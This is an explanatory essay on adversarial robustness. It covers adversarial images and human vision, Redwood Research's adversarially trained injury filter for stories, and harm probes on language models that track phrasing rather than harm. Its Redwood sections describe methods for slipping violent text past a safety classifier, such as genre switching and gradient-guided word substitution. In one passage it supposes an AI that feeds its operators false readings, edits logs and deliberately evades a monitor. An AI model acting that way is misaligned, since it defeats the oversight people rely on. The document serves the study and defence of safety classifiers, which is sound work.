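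Still, the results undermine the idea that human judgement is stable wherever nobody has noticed a problem. People had seemed immune to changes of this size because earlier tests used random noise or ordinary networks, neither of which finds the changes that affect people. An attacker can compute a gradient through a network but not through a person's visual system, so attacks on people must use a network as a rough substitute. Human vision could therefore have more of these weak points than the experiments suggest.

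### The set of images a network calls a cat

The attacks so far started from photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked instead which of all possible images a network would confidently accept as a cat. For each class c, they defined the set of images x for which

p(c | x) > 0.9

where p is the probability that the network gives to the class. They call this set a perceptual manifold, though "confident set" is a plainer name.

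To draw an image from the set, they start with static, setting every pixel value to a random number between 0 and 1. They then take gradient steps, as an attacker would, keeping every value in that range, until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9. They repeat this from new static each time to get a large sample.

They estimated the dimension of the set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary, by two methods. The participation ratio uses the variance λ of the samples along each of their main directions:

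d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in five directions and not at all in the rest, d is 5. If they vary in only two directions, with variances 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them.

The other method, called two nearest neighbours, divides each sample's distance to its second-closest neighbour by its distance to the closest. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds m is 1/mᵈ, so half the ratios exceed 2 in one dimension but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The method underestimates the dimension when samples are scarce, so its large values are lower bounds.

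| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident set of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Larger photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| Set of images that CLIP matches closely to a caption | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP, in the last row, is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and it gives each pair a similarity score. Salvatore and colleagues collected images that scored at least 0.6 with captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and with a caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set for the random letters was as large as the set for bedrooms, and the samples from both looked like static.

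### From dimension to nearness

Why should a high-dimensional set make a network easy to attack? Salvatore and colleagues answer with a simple model in which the confident set is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions of image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is a kind of average radius. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, so every direction in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In a direction where the ellipsoid extends, part or all of the difference can disappear. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

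The same formula shows that the argument needs a set that is large as well as high-dimensional. An ellipsoid can extend in all 3,072 directions and still be tiny. R is then close to zero, and the squared distance returns to about 512, the typical value for two random images. A set can also lie close to many points without being large, as the two spheres showed and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes about high dimensions in general.

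A squared distance of 50 is also far more than an ordinary attack needs. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The model explains why a random image is closer to "cat" than to another random image, but not why such small changes are enough to fool a classifier. In measurements on real networks, the squared distance fell from about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension towards zero for those with the highest.

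This last result makes the figure of 3,060 harder to interpret. If the search hardly changes the static before the network confidently accepts it, much of the measured dimension may come from the starting static, which varies in every direction. The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People would still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint static added, and that static could vary in all 3,072 directions. The set of images that people would accept as cats is therefore much larger than a set of cat photographs, and it could have full dimension by some measures.

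Even if these objections are right, a very small change to almost any image of static can make an ordinary network confidently label it a cat, and a different small change can make it just as confidently a truck. No person sees static as close to a picture of a cat or a truck.

### The test on 18 networks

If large confident sets make networks vulnerable, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the dimension of these sets fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. As the dimension fell, the sets also got farther from random static. But even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

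Samples from the most robust networks sometimes looked like real animals. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, all from classes with a participation ratio of 140 or less. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its lowest participation ratio was 1,397.

These results fit the animal experiment, since a search through a hardened network finds features that people recognise. They are weaker evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Hardened networks generally assign lower probabilities, typically 60% to 70% for the right class on pictures they classify correctly. A search that must reach 90% therefore has to move further from its starting static, and this alone could lower the measured dimension. The 90% threshold also excludes many ordinary cat photographs from the network's set of cats. This problem is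 worse for CLIP, where a cat photograph typically scores only about 0.3 with a caption like "an image of a cat", half the score the set requires.

### Static and the missing "none of these"

A CIFAR-10 network must assign every image to one of ten classes, and it has no class for images that show nothing. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that a classifier's regions must divide up the whole space of possible images, so with m classes each region fills 1/m of the space on average, or a tenth for CIFAR-10. Almost all of that space is static. Even a network that could tell cats from trucks perfectly would have to assign static to one of the ten classes.

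The network could still avoid a confident answer by giving each class 10%, the closest thing to "none of these" that ten probabilities allow. But ordinary training includes no static and never rewards that answer. A confident "cat" on static therefore shows that the network cannot detect when an image belongs to none of its classes, not that it draws the line between cats and trucks in the wrong place.

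People also give odd answers when they have no way to decline. Gaziv and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that started from static instead of photographs, and participants had to press one of nine buttons. They chose the intended animal 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, although for some animals the altered static did not look convincing.

CLIP's similarity score does not force a choice between classes, so CLIP could have given static a low score with every caption. Its high scores for static therefore suggest a problem beyond the lack of a "none of the above" option. The gibberish caption "kjdbfkw" is evidence against blaming CLIP's concept of a bedroom in particular, because that caption has no concept behind it. CLIP seems to be bad at rejecting optimised static, whatever the caption.

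Harm classifiers differ from image classifiers because "harmless" is often the right label for meaningless text. For both, inputs that people can sort are a better test of the concept.

### Pictures that split two hardened networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using controversial stimuli, inputs made so that two models confidently disagree. When an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used such stimuli to compare an ordinary network with a hardened one, people usually agreed with the hardened one. But when that study compared two hardened networks, the search for controversial stimuli often produced pictures that people could not recognise.

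To avoid this, Reznik and colleagues did not adjust pixels directly. They searched through the inputs to BigGAN, a program that generates realistic images, so every candidate had some object-like form. For two networks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and two different classes A and B, the search minimised

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

This sum is small only when one network is confident that the picture shows A and the other is confident that it shows B. For example, one network might classify the picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever.

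The researchers used four hardened ImageNet networks, which form six pairs, and eight classes, which form 56 ordered pairs. They kept three pictures for each combination of network pair and class pair, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, with no time limit, so each picture was judged by ten people. For each picture, participants chose between the two classes and reported how sure they were.

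Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, where guessing would give 50%. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or on answers that people gave with certainty. Two of the four networks showed a weak match with people when the analysis included the strength of each preference.

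The way the team chose the pictures partly explains why these figures look so bad. Suppose two networks each agree with people on 99% of all pictures and make their mistakes on different ones. If a researcher keeps only the pictures on which the networks disagree, one of the two is wrong every time, and each will be right about half the time. In the experiment too, every answer a person gave matched exactly one of the two networks being compared, so their scores had to add up to 100%, and the average over all four networks had to be 50%.

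But any one network could have scored well above 50% if it alone had sorted pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each network's preferences in turn, and the network they had copied scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real scores show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but not how far all four are from people.

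Seventeen other hardened networks provide better evidence because they played no part in making the pictures, so the selection did not force their scores towards 50%. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, with a range from 60.7% to 73.2%, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The original four did about as well as the 17 on pictures made to split other pairs, scoring between 64.6% and 72.0%.

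The gap of 14 percentage points shows that there are many pictures on which people mostly agree and hardened networks judge differently. It is not an estimate for ordinary photographs, because the pictures were meant to be hard for hardened networks. Nobody had searched for pictures on which people would disagree with each other. If such a search were possible, people might agree less often on the pictures it found.

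The drop from about 67% to 50% when a network is the target suggests that many errors are specific to that network, like the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found in ordinary networks. Pairs of the 17 networks also agreed only 67.2% of the time. Each hardened network seems to have learned its own boundary where training did not settle the matter, rather than sharing a single alien concept of "lion" with the others. Nobody separately measured the networks' internal judgements, so the errors count as wrong concepts only by default.

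### Stability without agreement

A classifier that labels every image "cat" has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, because no change to an image can alter its answer, yet it cannot distinguish cats from anything else. Robust accuracy is a better measure because it requires answers to be correct as well as stable, but it covers only changes within a short distance of test photographs. Adversarial training gives no direct guidance about images further away.

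Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found only small correlations between robust accuracy and agreement with people, all statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was small and included only hardened networks, so hardening may still improve agreement at first, and Golan's earlier result suggests that it does. But a developer choosing between two hardened networks could not assume that the more robust one would agree with people more often.

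Hardening can even reduce a classifier's agreement with people. Tramèr and colleagues looked for ways to alter images of handwritten digits so that people see a different digit but the network's label stays the same. Their program took an image of one digit, found the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changed the first to look more like the second, within a fixed limit. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images.

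One network in the test came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter its correct answer. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the original label stayed correct after every allowed change. Hand-made changes within the same limit led people to agree on a new digit in 88% of cases. The network kept its old answers and matched people's labels on only 12% of the digits changed by hand, and on 63% of those changed by the program.

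An unprotected network did better on this test than five hardened ones. Among the program's pictures that had changed people's answers at the same limit, it matched the new label 51% of the time, while the hardened networks matched it between 8% and 27% of the time. Some of those changes were larger than the hardened networks were built to withstand, but networks trained against smaller changes also did worse than the unprotected one.

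Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are too robust. In the standard digit dataset, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well, and small changes hardly affect it. A network that relies on this count will resist attacks and do well on the usual test, but it will miss the few strokes that turn an 8 into a 3. Hardening can thus favour a pattern that people can see but do not consider decisive. Ilyas and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which ordinary training can favour fragile patterns that people cannot see.

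A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed two pictures of the same digit closer together than two pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the digits, because anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by comparing it with one example of each digit and choosing the closest. Choosing which changes a network should ignore therefore requires already having the concept, for digits as well as for harm.

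## A story filter trained to block every injury

No program can settle whether a reworded text still describes harm, so people have to check. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, used more than 100 human labellers. Redwood wanted a filter that would never let a description of an injury through, even when someone was trying to get one past it. Physical injury stood in for whatever a future AI must not do even once. Redwood chose it because people need no special training to recognise it and a small model can learn to detect it fairly well.

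The system receives three sentences from a story and has to add a fourth that introduces no new injury. A language model, GPT-Neo, which the team had trained further on fan fiction, proposes a sentence. The classifier then scores it between 0 and 1. If the score is above a cutoff, the system discards the sentence and asks for another, up to 100 times. A catastrophe, for the purposes of the experiment, is an injurious sentence that the classifier accepts. (By mistake, the team trained the generator on only the start of an alphabetical list of stories, so a great many of its sentences involve a teenage spy called Alex Rider.)

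### Three rounds of attack

The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a text model with 304 million parameters, which was small even in 2022. Its initial training set had 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets contain a new injury, so the team searched for violent passages with rules of thumb, such as looking for "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". Labellers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the team counted "Unsure" as injurious in training to make the filter cautious.

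In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once it scored below 5%, provided they believed it still described an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the successful attacks with new names and details, and people labelled the versions that got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.

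In the third round, the contractors had better tools for editing a violent snippet. The page highlighted the words with the largest gradients, and clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This resembles the attacks on image classifiers, except that a person has to make sure the text still describes an injury. The round produced 4,904 training examples. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, removing some ordinary snippets to keep the total the same.

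In one published session, the original text had a narrator who expects to search more than a hundred bodies in a building, and it scored 0.67. After 23 minutes of substitutions with the tools, the score was 0.002. By then the narrator was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and a reader would have trouble telling who, if anyone, had been hurt.

The team also tried to train a language model to write attacks, with little success. They could not reward it for fooling the classifier, because only a person could confirm that the text involved an injury. Instead they rewarded it for text that two classifiers disagreed on, but this was often harmless text that one of them had wrongly flagged.

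### What the retraining changed

The team set the cutoff at about 0.2%, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce the stories' quality. Raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. At that cutoff, each classifier missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of 100,033 snippets, and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

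The original classifier, which had seen no attacks, missed 2, the same number as the final one. Its reliability on ordinary text therefore came mostly from the very low cutoff. A cutoff that low works for stories because they can continue in many ways. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), the project's leader agreed that a task with fewer acceptable answers would probably leave less room for caution.

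A count of misses is also not quite the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose a prompt breaks off in the middle of a sword fight and the classifier rejects 19 of every 20 proposed sentences. The system keeps asking until one gets through, which gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. To allow for this, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the share a(x) of sentences that the classifier accepts after each prompt x, and gave each accepted snippet the weight 1/a(x):

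failure rate = (total weight of accepted injurious snippets) / (total weight of all accepted snippets)

An accepted sentence from the sword fight counts 20 times because the filter would have let through only one in 20 of the sentences sampled for that prompt. The estimated failure rate was 3.0 per 100,000 sentences for the original classifier and 2.2 for the final one, but the error ranges are so wide that the difference means little. Both rates are roughly a thousand times lower than the rate without a filter.

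Retraining helped more against deliberate attacks. Contractors with the tools took an average of 13 minutes to find a successful attack on the original classifier and 26 minutes on the final one. Without the tools, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions, so retraining seems to have fixed weaknesses without adding many new ones.

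The remaining attacks were milder too. In the worst of ten sampled against the original classifier, a character insists that his hand is fine and is told, "It's your only one!" In the worst of ten against the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died.

Contractors could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour, and Redwood soon decided that its first announcement had been too positive. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), describes an attack that a colleague found in about 40 minutes. In it, a couple are enjoying the light and the flowers. The next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and runs on into a list of patrol vehicles, watercraft and night-time spying. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of being injurious,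 low enough to pass.

### Misunderstood, borderline and explicit injuries

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, distinguishes two ways this kind of training can go wrong. An AI may misunderstand the world. It might have learned not to murder, for example, but sell food laced with arsenic because it does not know that arsenic kills. Or it may understand the world but learn a different category from the one its trainers intended. If none of the training examples involved children, it might learn only not to murder adults, even though it knows that children are human.

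The arsenic case is a comprehension failure, and the case of the children shows a wrong concept. Alexander's division leaves out implementation failures. Redwood's published misses include at least one clear comprehension failure, several cases where people might disagree, and a few that are much harder to excuse.

Surge AI, the firm that supplied many of the contractors, gives an example of the first. Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. In the next sentence, the timer unfortunately runs out. That sentence isn't violent by itself, so a reader has to combine it with the earlier condition to infer the injury. Alexander treats the classifier's error here as a failure to model the world, which seems right. In the ordinary test, the classifier blocked almost all sentences that state an injury plainly, as a sentence in which the crate crushes her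 legs would.

Early in the project, the team roughly checked for misunderstanding by having a language model continue the story. In one missed snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the text then says "they were successful". Smaller models continued as if nothing bad had happened to Fil, but the largest GPT-3 model did not make this mistake. In another missed snippet, the narrator fires a gun at a man and "It had the effect that you'd expect." The story generator continued as if someone had been hurt, although the classifier had let the sentence through. The gunshot is therefore a better candidate for a fault other than misunderstanding. But the generator and the classifier were separate models, so the generator's continuation does not show that the classifier had also interpreted the scene correctly.

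People might disagree about other misses. Ziegler's retrospective gives an example typical of what the contractors found. A woman has just slit someone's throat, and a companion remarks on how hard she made it look. She answers that it looked so easy yesterday that she thought she would try it. This implies only indirectly that someone else's throat was slit the day before. If people would still disagree after careful thought, there is no settled human judgement for the classifier to get wrong, so such a miss supports neither reading.

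The misses on ordinary text look similar. The four classifiers together missed only four different examples. In one, a character is told that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he was injured or drunk. The team called only one of the four clearly injurious. That sentence mentions a character who has died, and the final classifier caught it.

The exploding-eyes example fits neither description, because nobody who reads "he died instantly" could miss the death or doubt that it counts. Alexander suggests that the attack works by changing genre. It opens with a gentle romance, describes the violence in a few strange words, and then abruptly switches to a very different kind of text. Other attacks used the same method, and one lowered the filter's score for a stabbing in the face to 0.03% by surrounding it with descriptions of silken hair and lustful looks.

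If Alexander is right, the classifier may have learned a wrong concept, something like "a violent scene" instead of "someone gets hurt". The two occur together in almost all fiction, but a character can be injured in a single clause without the passage being a violent scene.

Some of the classifiers' false positives fit this explanation. One classifier rejected 100 continuations in a row for a passage about abnormal heart rhythms, and another did the same for a passage about eye colour. Both passages sound medical, but neither describes anyone being hurt. With a cutoff of 0.2%, a slight resemblance to violence is enough for a rejection, so these cases are weaker evidence about the classifiers' concept of harm than they would be at a cutoff of 50%.

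The attack might also have succeeded against a classifier with the right concept of harm. The classifier might represent the death internally, and the surrounding romance and espionage might then outweigh it in the final score. A probe of the classifier's internal state could have helped to decide between this explanation and a wrong concept, but the highlighting in Redwood's tool could not, because it measures only how each word affects the output. Without a measurement of the internal state, the failure on the exploding eyes is attributed to a wrong concept only by default, so it is weak evidence for one.

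### Eight pages on what counts as an injury

Both explanations assume there was one human concept of injury to learn. Under Redwood's definition, the last sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural interpretation, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier one was worse than the reader would have expected. Injuries included illness and death, and had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

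This did not settle every case, and the labelling guide grew to eight pages. According to Alexander, hurting a vampire, a dragon or a werewolf counted as injury, just as hurting a person did, but hurting a skeleton, a zombie or an AI did not. Surge AI mentions the question of whether a hard shove is violent.

The ordinary meaning of "injury" doesn't settle how the word applies to vampires, so somebody at Redwood had to decide. The classifier never saw the guide containing these rulings and had to infer them from whatever labelled examples involved the undead. A mistake about a zombie is therefore weak evidence about whether the classifier had learned what injury is, since an untrained person without the guide could easily make the same mistake.

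Even the requirement that the injury be new makes Redwood's definition differ from ordinary usage. In one test snippet, a boy has cut himself, and the last sentence reports that it didn't hurt. Most people would say this passage contains an injury. Redwood's rules classed the last sentence as harmless, but all four classifiers flagged it.

Four sentences may also contain too little information to judge from. Filan gave the example of the *Animorphs* books, in which the killing of alien creatures might not look violent to a reader who does not know the story.

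Pairs of labellers disagreed on only 391 of the 100,033 ordinary test snippets, or 0.39%. But the great majority of those snippets were obviously harmless, and 391 is large compared with the 2,447 that the final labels marked as injurious. It is also more than a hundred times the number of misses. A difference of a few misses may therefore depend as much on who settled the disputed labels as on the classifier.

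Labellers disagreed about the adversarial snippets 10.2% of the time. By mistake, the labelling page for the test sets had no "Unsure" option, so people had to choose "Yes" or "No". Ziegler and colleagues say that many borderline attacks got a "Yes" as a result. Some of the attacks counted as successful were therefore cases where the human concept of injury was unclear.

Injury is one of the easier kinds of harm to agree on. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of language-model answers that may harm disabled people, measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa:

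κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of items and would have agreed on 70% by chance, κ is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The study's average κ was 0.31 for the choice between "harmful" and "safe". Agreement was among the highest for physical harm, but κ was only 0.09 for answers that express pity.

AI labellers also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models that labelled the same chat exchanges for safety and found that every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the exchanges. It notes that earlier work found more disagreement among people than among models.

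More careful labelling would reduce disagreement between labellers, but much of it seems to have causes other than carelessness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement often reflected real ambiguity, and describes a safety dataset in which labellers' demographic backgrounds predicted how they would disagree. In such cases a majority vote can produce labels that match nobody's concept exactly, so a classifier that learned them perfectly would still differ from every labeller.

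Nearly everyone agreed on the core cases of injury, but Redwood partly had to invent the answers for borderline ones. Failures on borderline cases can't show much about the classifier's concept, but the exploding eyes are a core case.

### Too small a model, or the wrong lesson?

Redwood blamed many of the failures on the classifier's limited ability. If it did not understand that a scene involved an injury, it could let the sentence through however well it had been trained. Ziegler's retrospective reports a follow-up result that also points to limited ability. The classifier had never really fitted the attacks it trained on, and at a cutoff of 50% it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had marked about two-thirds of that set as injurious.

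This result is consistent with the doubling of attack times because the filter's working cutoff was about 0.2%, not 50%. At that very cautious cutoff, the classifier blocked most attacks of the kinds it had trained on. Most of those attacks must have scored between the two cutoffs, well short of a confident prediction of injury.

Ziegler suspects that much of the gain came from recognising the style of the attacks. The contractors reused a few tactics, such as describing blood as "wine-colored wetness", and the substitution tool left oddities in the text. In the training data, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, compared with 10% of the original snippets, so strange, over-edited prose was itself a useful sign of injury. A classifier that relied on this sign would do better against the same contractors using the same tools, but would not get better at recognising a death described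 in some other way.

That matches what happened when Redwood's own researchers attacked the classifier. They used different tactics and within about an hour found explicit deaths that it missed. The contractors had rarely looked for such cases because they were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, which pushed them towards borderline cases. The classifier's training data therefore included few examples of the failures that mattered most. Ziegler thinks it would have worked better to reward the contractors for flagrant injuries and to retrain after many small batches of attacks.

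A larger model would probably have understood the timer and the crate. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested attacks on classifiers of many sizes and found that larger ones were not consistently harder to fool unless they had adversarial training. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example in that training, which would have helped Redwood, since it had only a few thousand of the best ones. But for every model in the study, attackers gained more than defenders when both sides doubled their computing power. The study suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if models and training keep growing. Companies now build their deployed classifiers on far more capable models, and attackers still sometimes get past them.

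In a small experiment reported in the comments on the retrospective, the researcher Quintin Pope gave GPT-3 the passage about the exploding eyes and asked whether it contained violence or injury. GPT-3 got it wrong when asked directly. When Pope's prompt led it through the text one piece at a time, it found no violence or injury in the opening sentences and then correctly identified the clause in which the man dies.

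Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had been built for a different model. He said a fair test would measure how long it took to find a failure in GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had failed on the passage when asked directly, and had got it right only with the step-by-step prompt.

Thomas is right that the test doesn't measure how robust GPT-3 would be under attack. An attacker who could see its step-by-step reasoning might find a passage that misleads the reasoning too, although the search would be harder without a single score to push down. But Pope also makes a good point. The weights were the same both times, so GPT-3 already had what it needed to recognise the death, but didn't use it when answering directly. This looks more like an implementation failure than a wrong concept, at least for GPT-3.

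The prompt also judged each piece of text separately, which would stop a change of genre from hiding the violent clause, so the success fits Alexander's explanation too. But the success was on a single passage, and Pope had adjusted the prompt's wording because a more standard version often led GPT-3 into confused reasoning. The result also does not show that Redwood's much smaller classifier had the same unused ability.

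### Catastrophes that require competence

Redwood concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. A classifier can let an injury through because it does not understand the text, and in Filan's interview Ziegler said he expected such mistakes to become rarer as AI improves. He worried most about catastrophes such as an AI breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding its operators false readings while it gathers power. An AI could not do this by accident, because it takes a long series of skilled steps. An AI able to carry them out must understand a good deal about what it is doing, so it should also be able to learn not to do it. In his retrospective, Ziegler calls this one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

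To study such cases, Ziegler proposed counting only injuries that the text describes vividly, and training the story generator itself to avoid them instead of putting a filter after it. The generator could then fail only if it had learned how people describe injuries, so one that had learned nothing about them would almost never fail.

The argument deals with comprehension failures, at least for skilled and deliberate acts, but it does much less to address wrong concepts. Someone can know how to do something without counting it as forbidden, as Alexander's example of the children shows. An AI could know exactly what its operators will see after it edits a log file and still class the edit as routine tidying. More skill would not correct that classification, and might let the AI apply it in more unusual situations.

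The classifier would have failed under the narrower definition too, because a man whose eyes explode and who dies on the spot has suffered a vividly described injury. Ziegler also wished that the team had judged the classifier by a strict definition and trained it on a wider one, to leave a safety margin. A margin protects against mistakes near the edge of what people count as injury. The exploding eyes were far from that edge, even though the classifier scored them as safe.

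Training the generator would probably help more, since a person wrote that sentence and a story generator would be very unlikely to produce it unprompted. But some safeguards will be separate systems that check another AI's work. The argument assumes that the system that has to recognise a catastrophe is also skilled enough to cause it, whereas a small monitor could fail to understand a plan devised by a more capable AI. Filan and Ziegler discussed a version of this worry in which a generator with its own aims deliberately writes text to get past the filter.

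Competence also makes failures harder to find in advance. Filan quotes an example from the project's paper of a model that misbehaves only when a hash of its input, a scrambled numerical summary, begins with 80 zeros. Such inputs might turn up when a model is in very wide use, but no attacker could find one by trial and error. One proposed answer, relaxed adversarial training, would require the attacker only to describe a situation in which the model would fail, not to construct the input. Redwood worked on the theory for a while, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that it "didn't go anywhere".

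## Detectors that learned wording instead of harm

Ziegler suspected that Redwood's classifier had partly learned the style of the attacks instead of the injuries in them. Other researchers have tested a similar suspicion on probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Many of these probes depended on how a request was worded. They failed even on ordinary requests that weren't designed to fool them, when those requests came from datasets they had not been trained on. These failures are the clearest evidence for the view that harm classifiers learn the wrong concept of harm.

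### Training a probe

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers. Each token's hidden state includes information from the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt.

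To build a probe, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record one hidden state h for each, and search for weights w and an offset b such that the score

w · h + b

comes out positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones. A few hundred labelled examples are enough, and the language model itself stays unchanged. Probes also cost very little to run, which is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) studies them as safeguards for production.

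### High scores at home, failure elsewhere

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish requests in one harmful collection from those in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Every probe correctly classified at least 98.8% of the held-out requests from the same two collections.

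The team then tested the probes on collections they had never seen, and the probes usually labeled the requests harmless. One probe, on Google's Gemma-3-27b, was trained on harmful requests from a set called ForbiddenQuestions and scored 99.4% on held-back requests. It caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench, another widely used set. Most of the other probes did somewhat better, but none of the 14 caught more than 30.5% of HarmBench or 43.4% of AdvBench. On Dolly, a collection of harmless requests that was also new to them, the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time.

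Probes on all seven models failed in the same direction, so the cause is more likely to be the training data than a quirk of one network. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do well in training and then miss nearly all of AdvBench. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes classified most of its requests as harmless.

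Wang and colleagues also checked whether the high scores required a language model. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which classify a request by how typical its words and short word sequences are of harmful and harmless requests. These classifiers don't use sentence meaning, yet they scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, on held-back requests from the collections they had trained on. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the words, reached 94% to 98%. A 99% score on these collections is therefore no evidence that a probe on the last layer uses more than word counts, though neither result proves that it relies on them.

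### One row of the results

To find out what the probes had learned, the team separated a request's harmfulness from its phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless requests to avoid the sentence patterns of the harmful ones.

Here are the results for a probe on Gemma-3-4b trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. The probe is correct when it calls a rewritten request harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means it still flagged 75.6% of the rewritten requests.

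| Requests | Harmful? | Phrased like AdvBench? | Accuracy | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 99.0% | about 99% |
| Innocent words substituted | No | Yes | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Substituted, then rephrased | No | No | 82.7% | 17.3% |

A detector of harm should flag only the original requests, while a detector of AdvBench's style should also flag the substituted requests and pass only the rephrased ones. Both would score close to 100% on the original requests, so the usual test cannot distinguish them. The probe behaved much more like the style detector. Removing the harm cut the share of requests it flagged by about 23 percentage points, and changing the phrasing cut it by another 58.

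The same pattern held across three models, four collections of harmful requests and two of harmless ones. Accuracy on the substituted requests never exceeded 37%. Rephrasing, which the team tried on AdvBench and HarmBench, brought it back to between 82.7% and 100%.

The team rephrased only the harmless requests, so the experiment didn't test whether the probes would also pass harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing, as a pure style detector would. The earlier results on HarmBench and AdvBench partly fill this gap, since the probes missed most of the harmful requests there, and those used phrasing the probes had not trained on. The substitutions are also slightly odd English, and some may have kept a trace of the original harm, but that is unlikely to account for three-quarters of them.

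Single words also affected the probes. The XSTest collection includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typos can break probes too, although they seldom change what a request means.

### Collections with a recognisable style

Phrasing predicts the label so well because of how the standard collections are worded. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of openly incriminating words and stock phrases such as "without getting caught", wording that someone actually planning fraud would seldom use.

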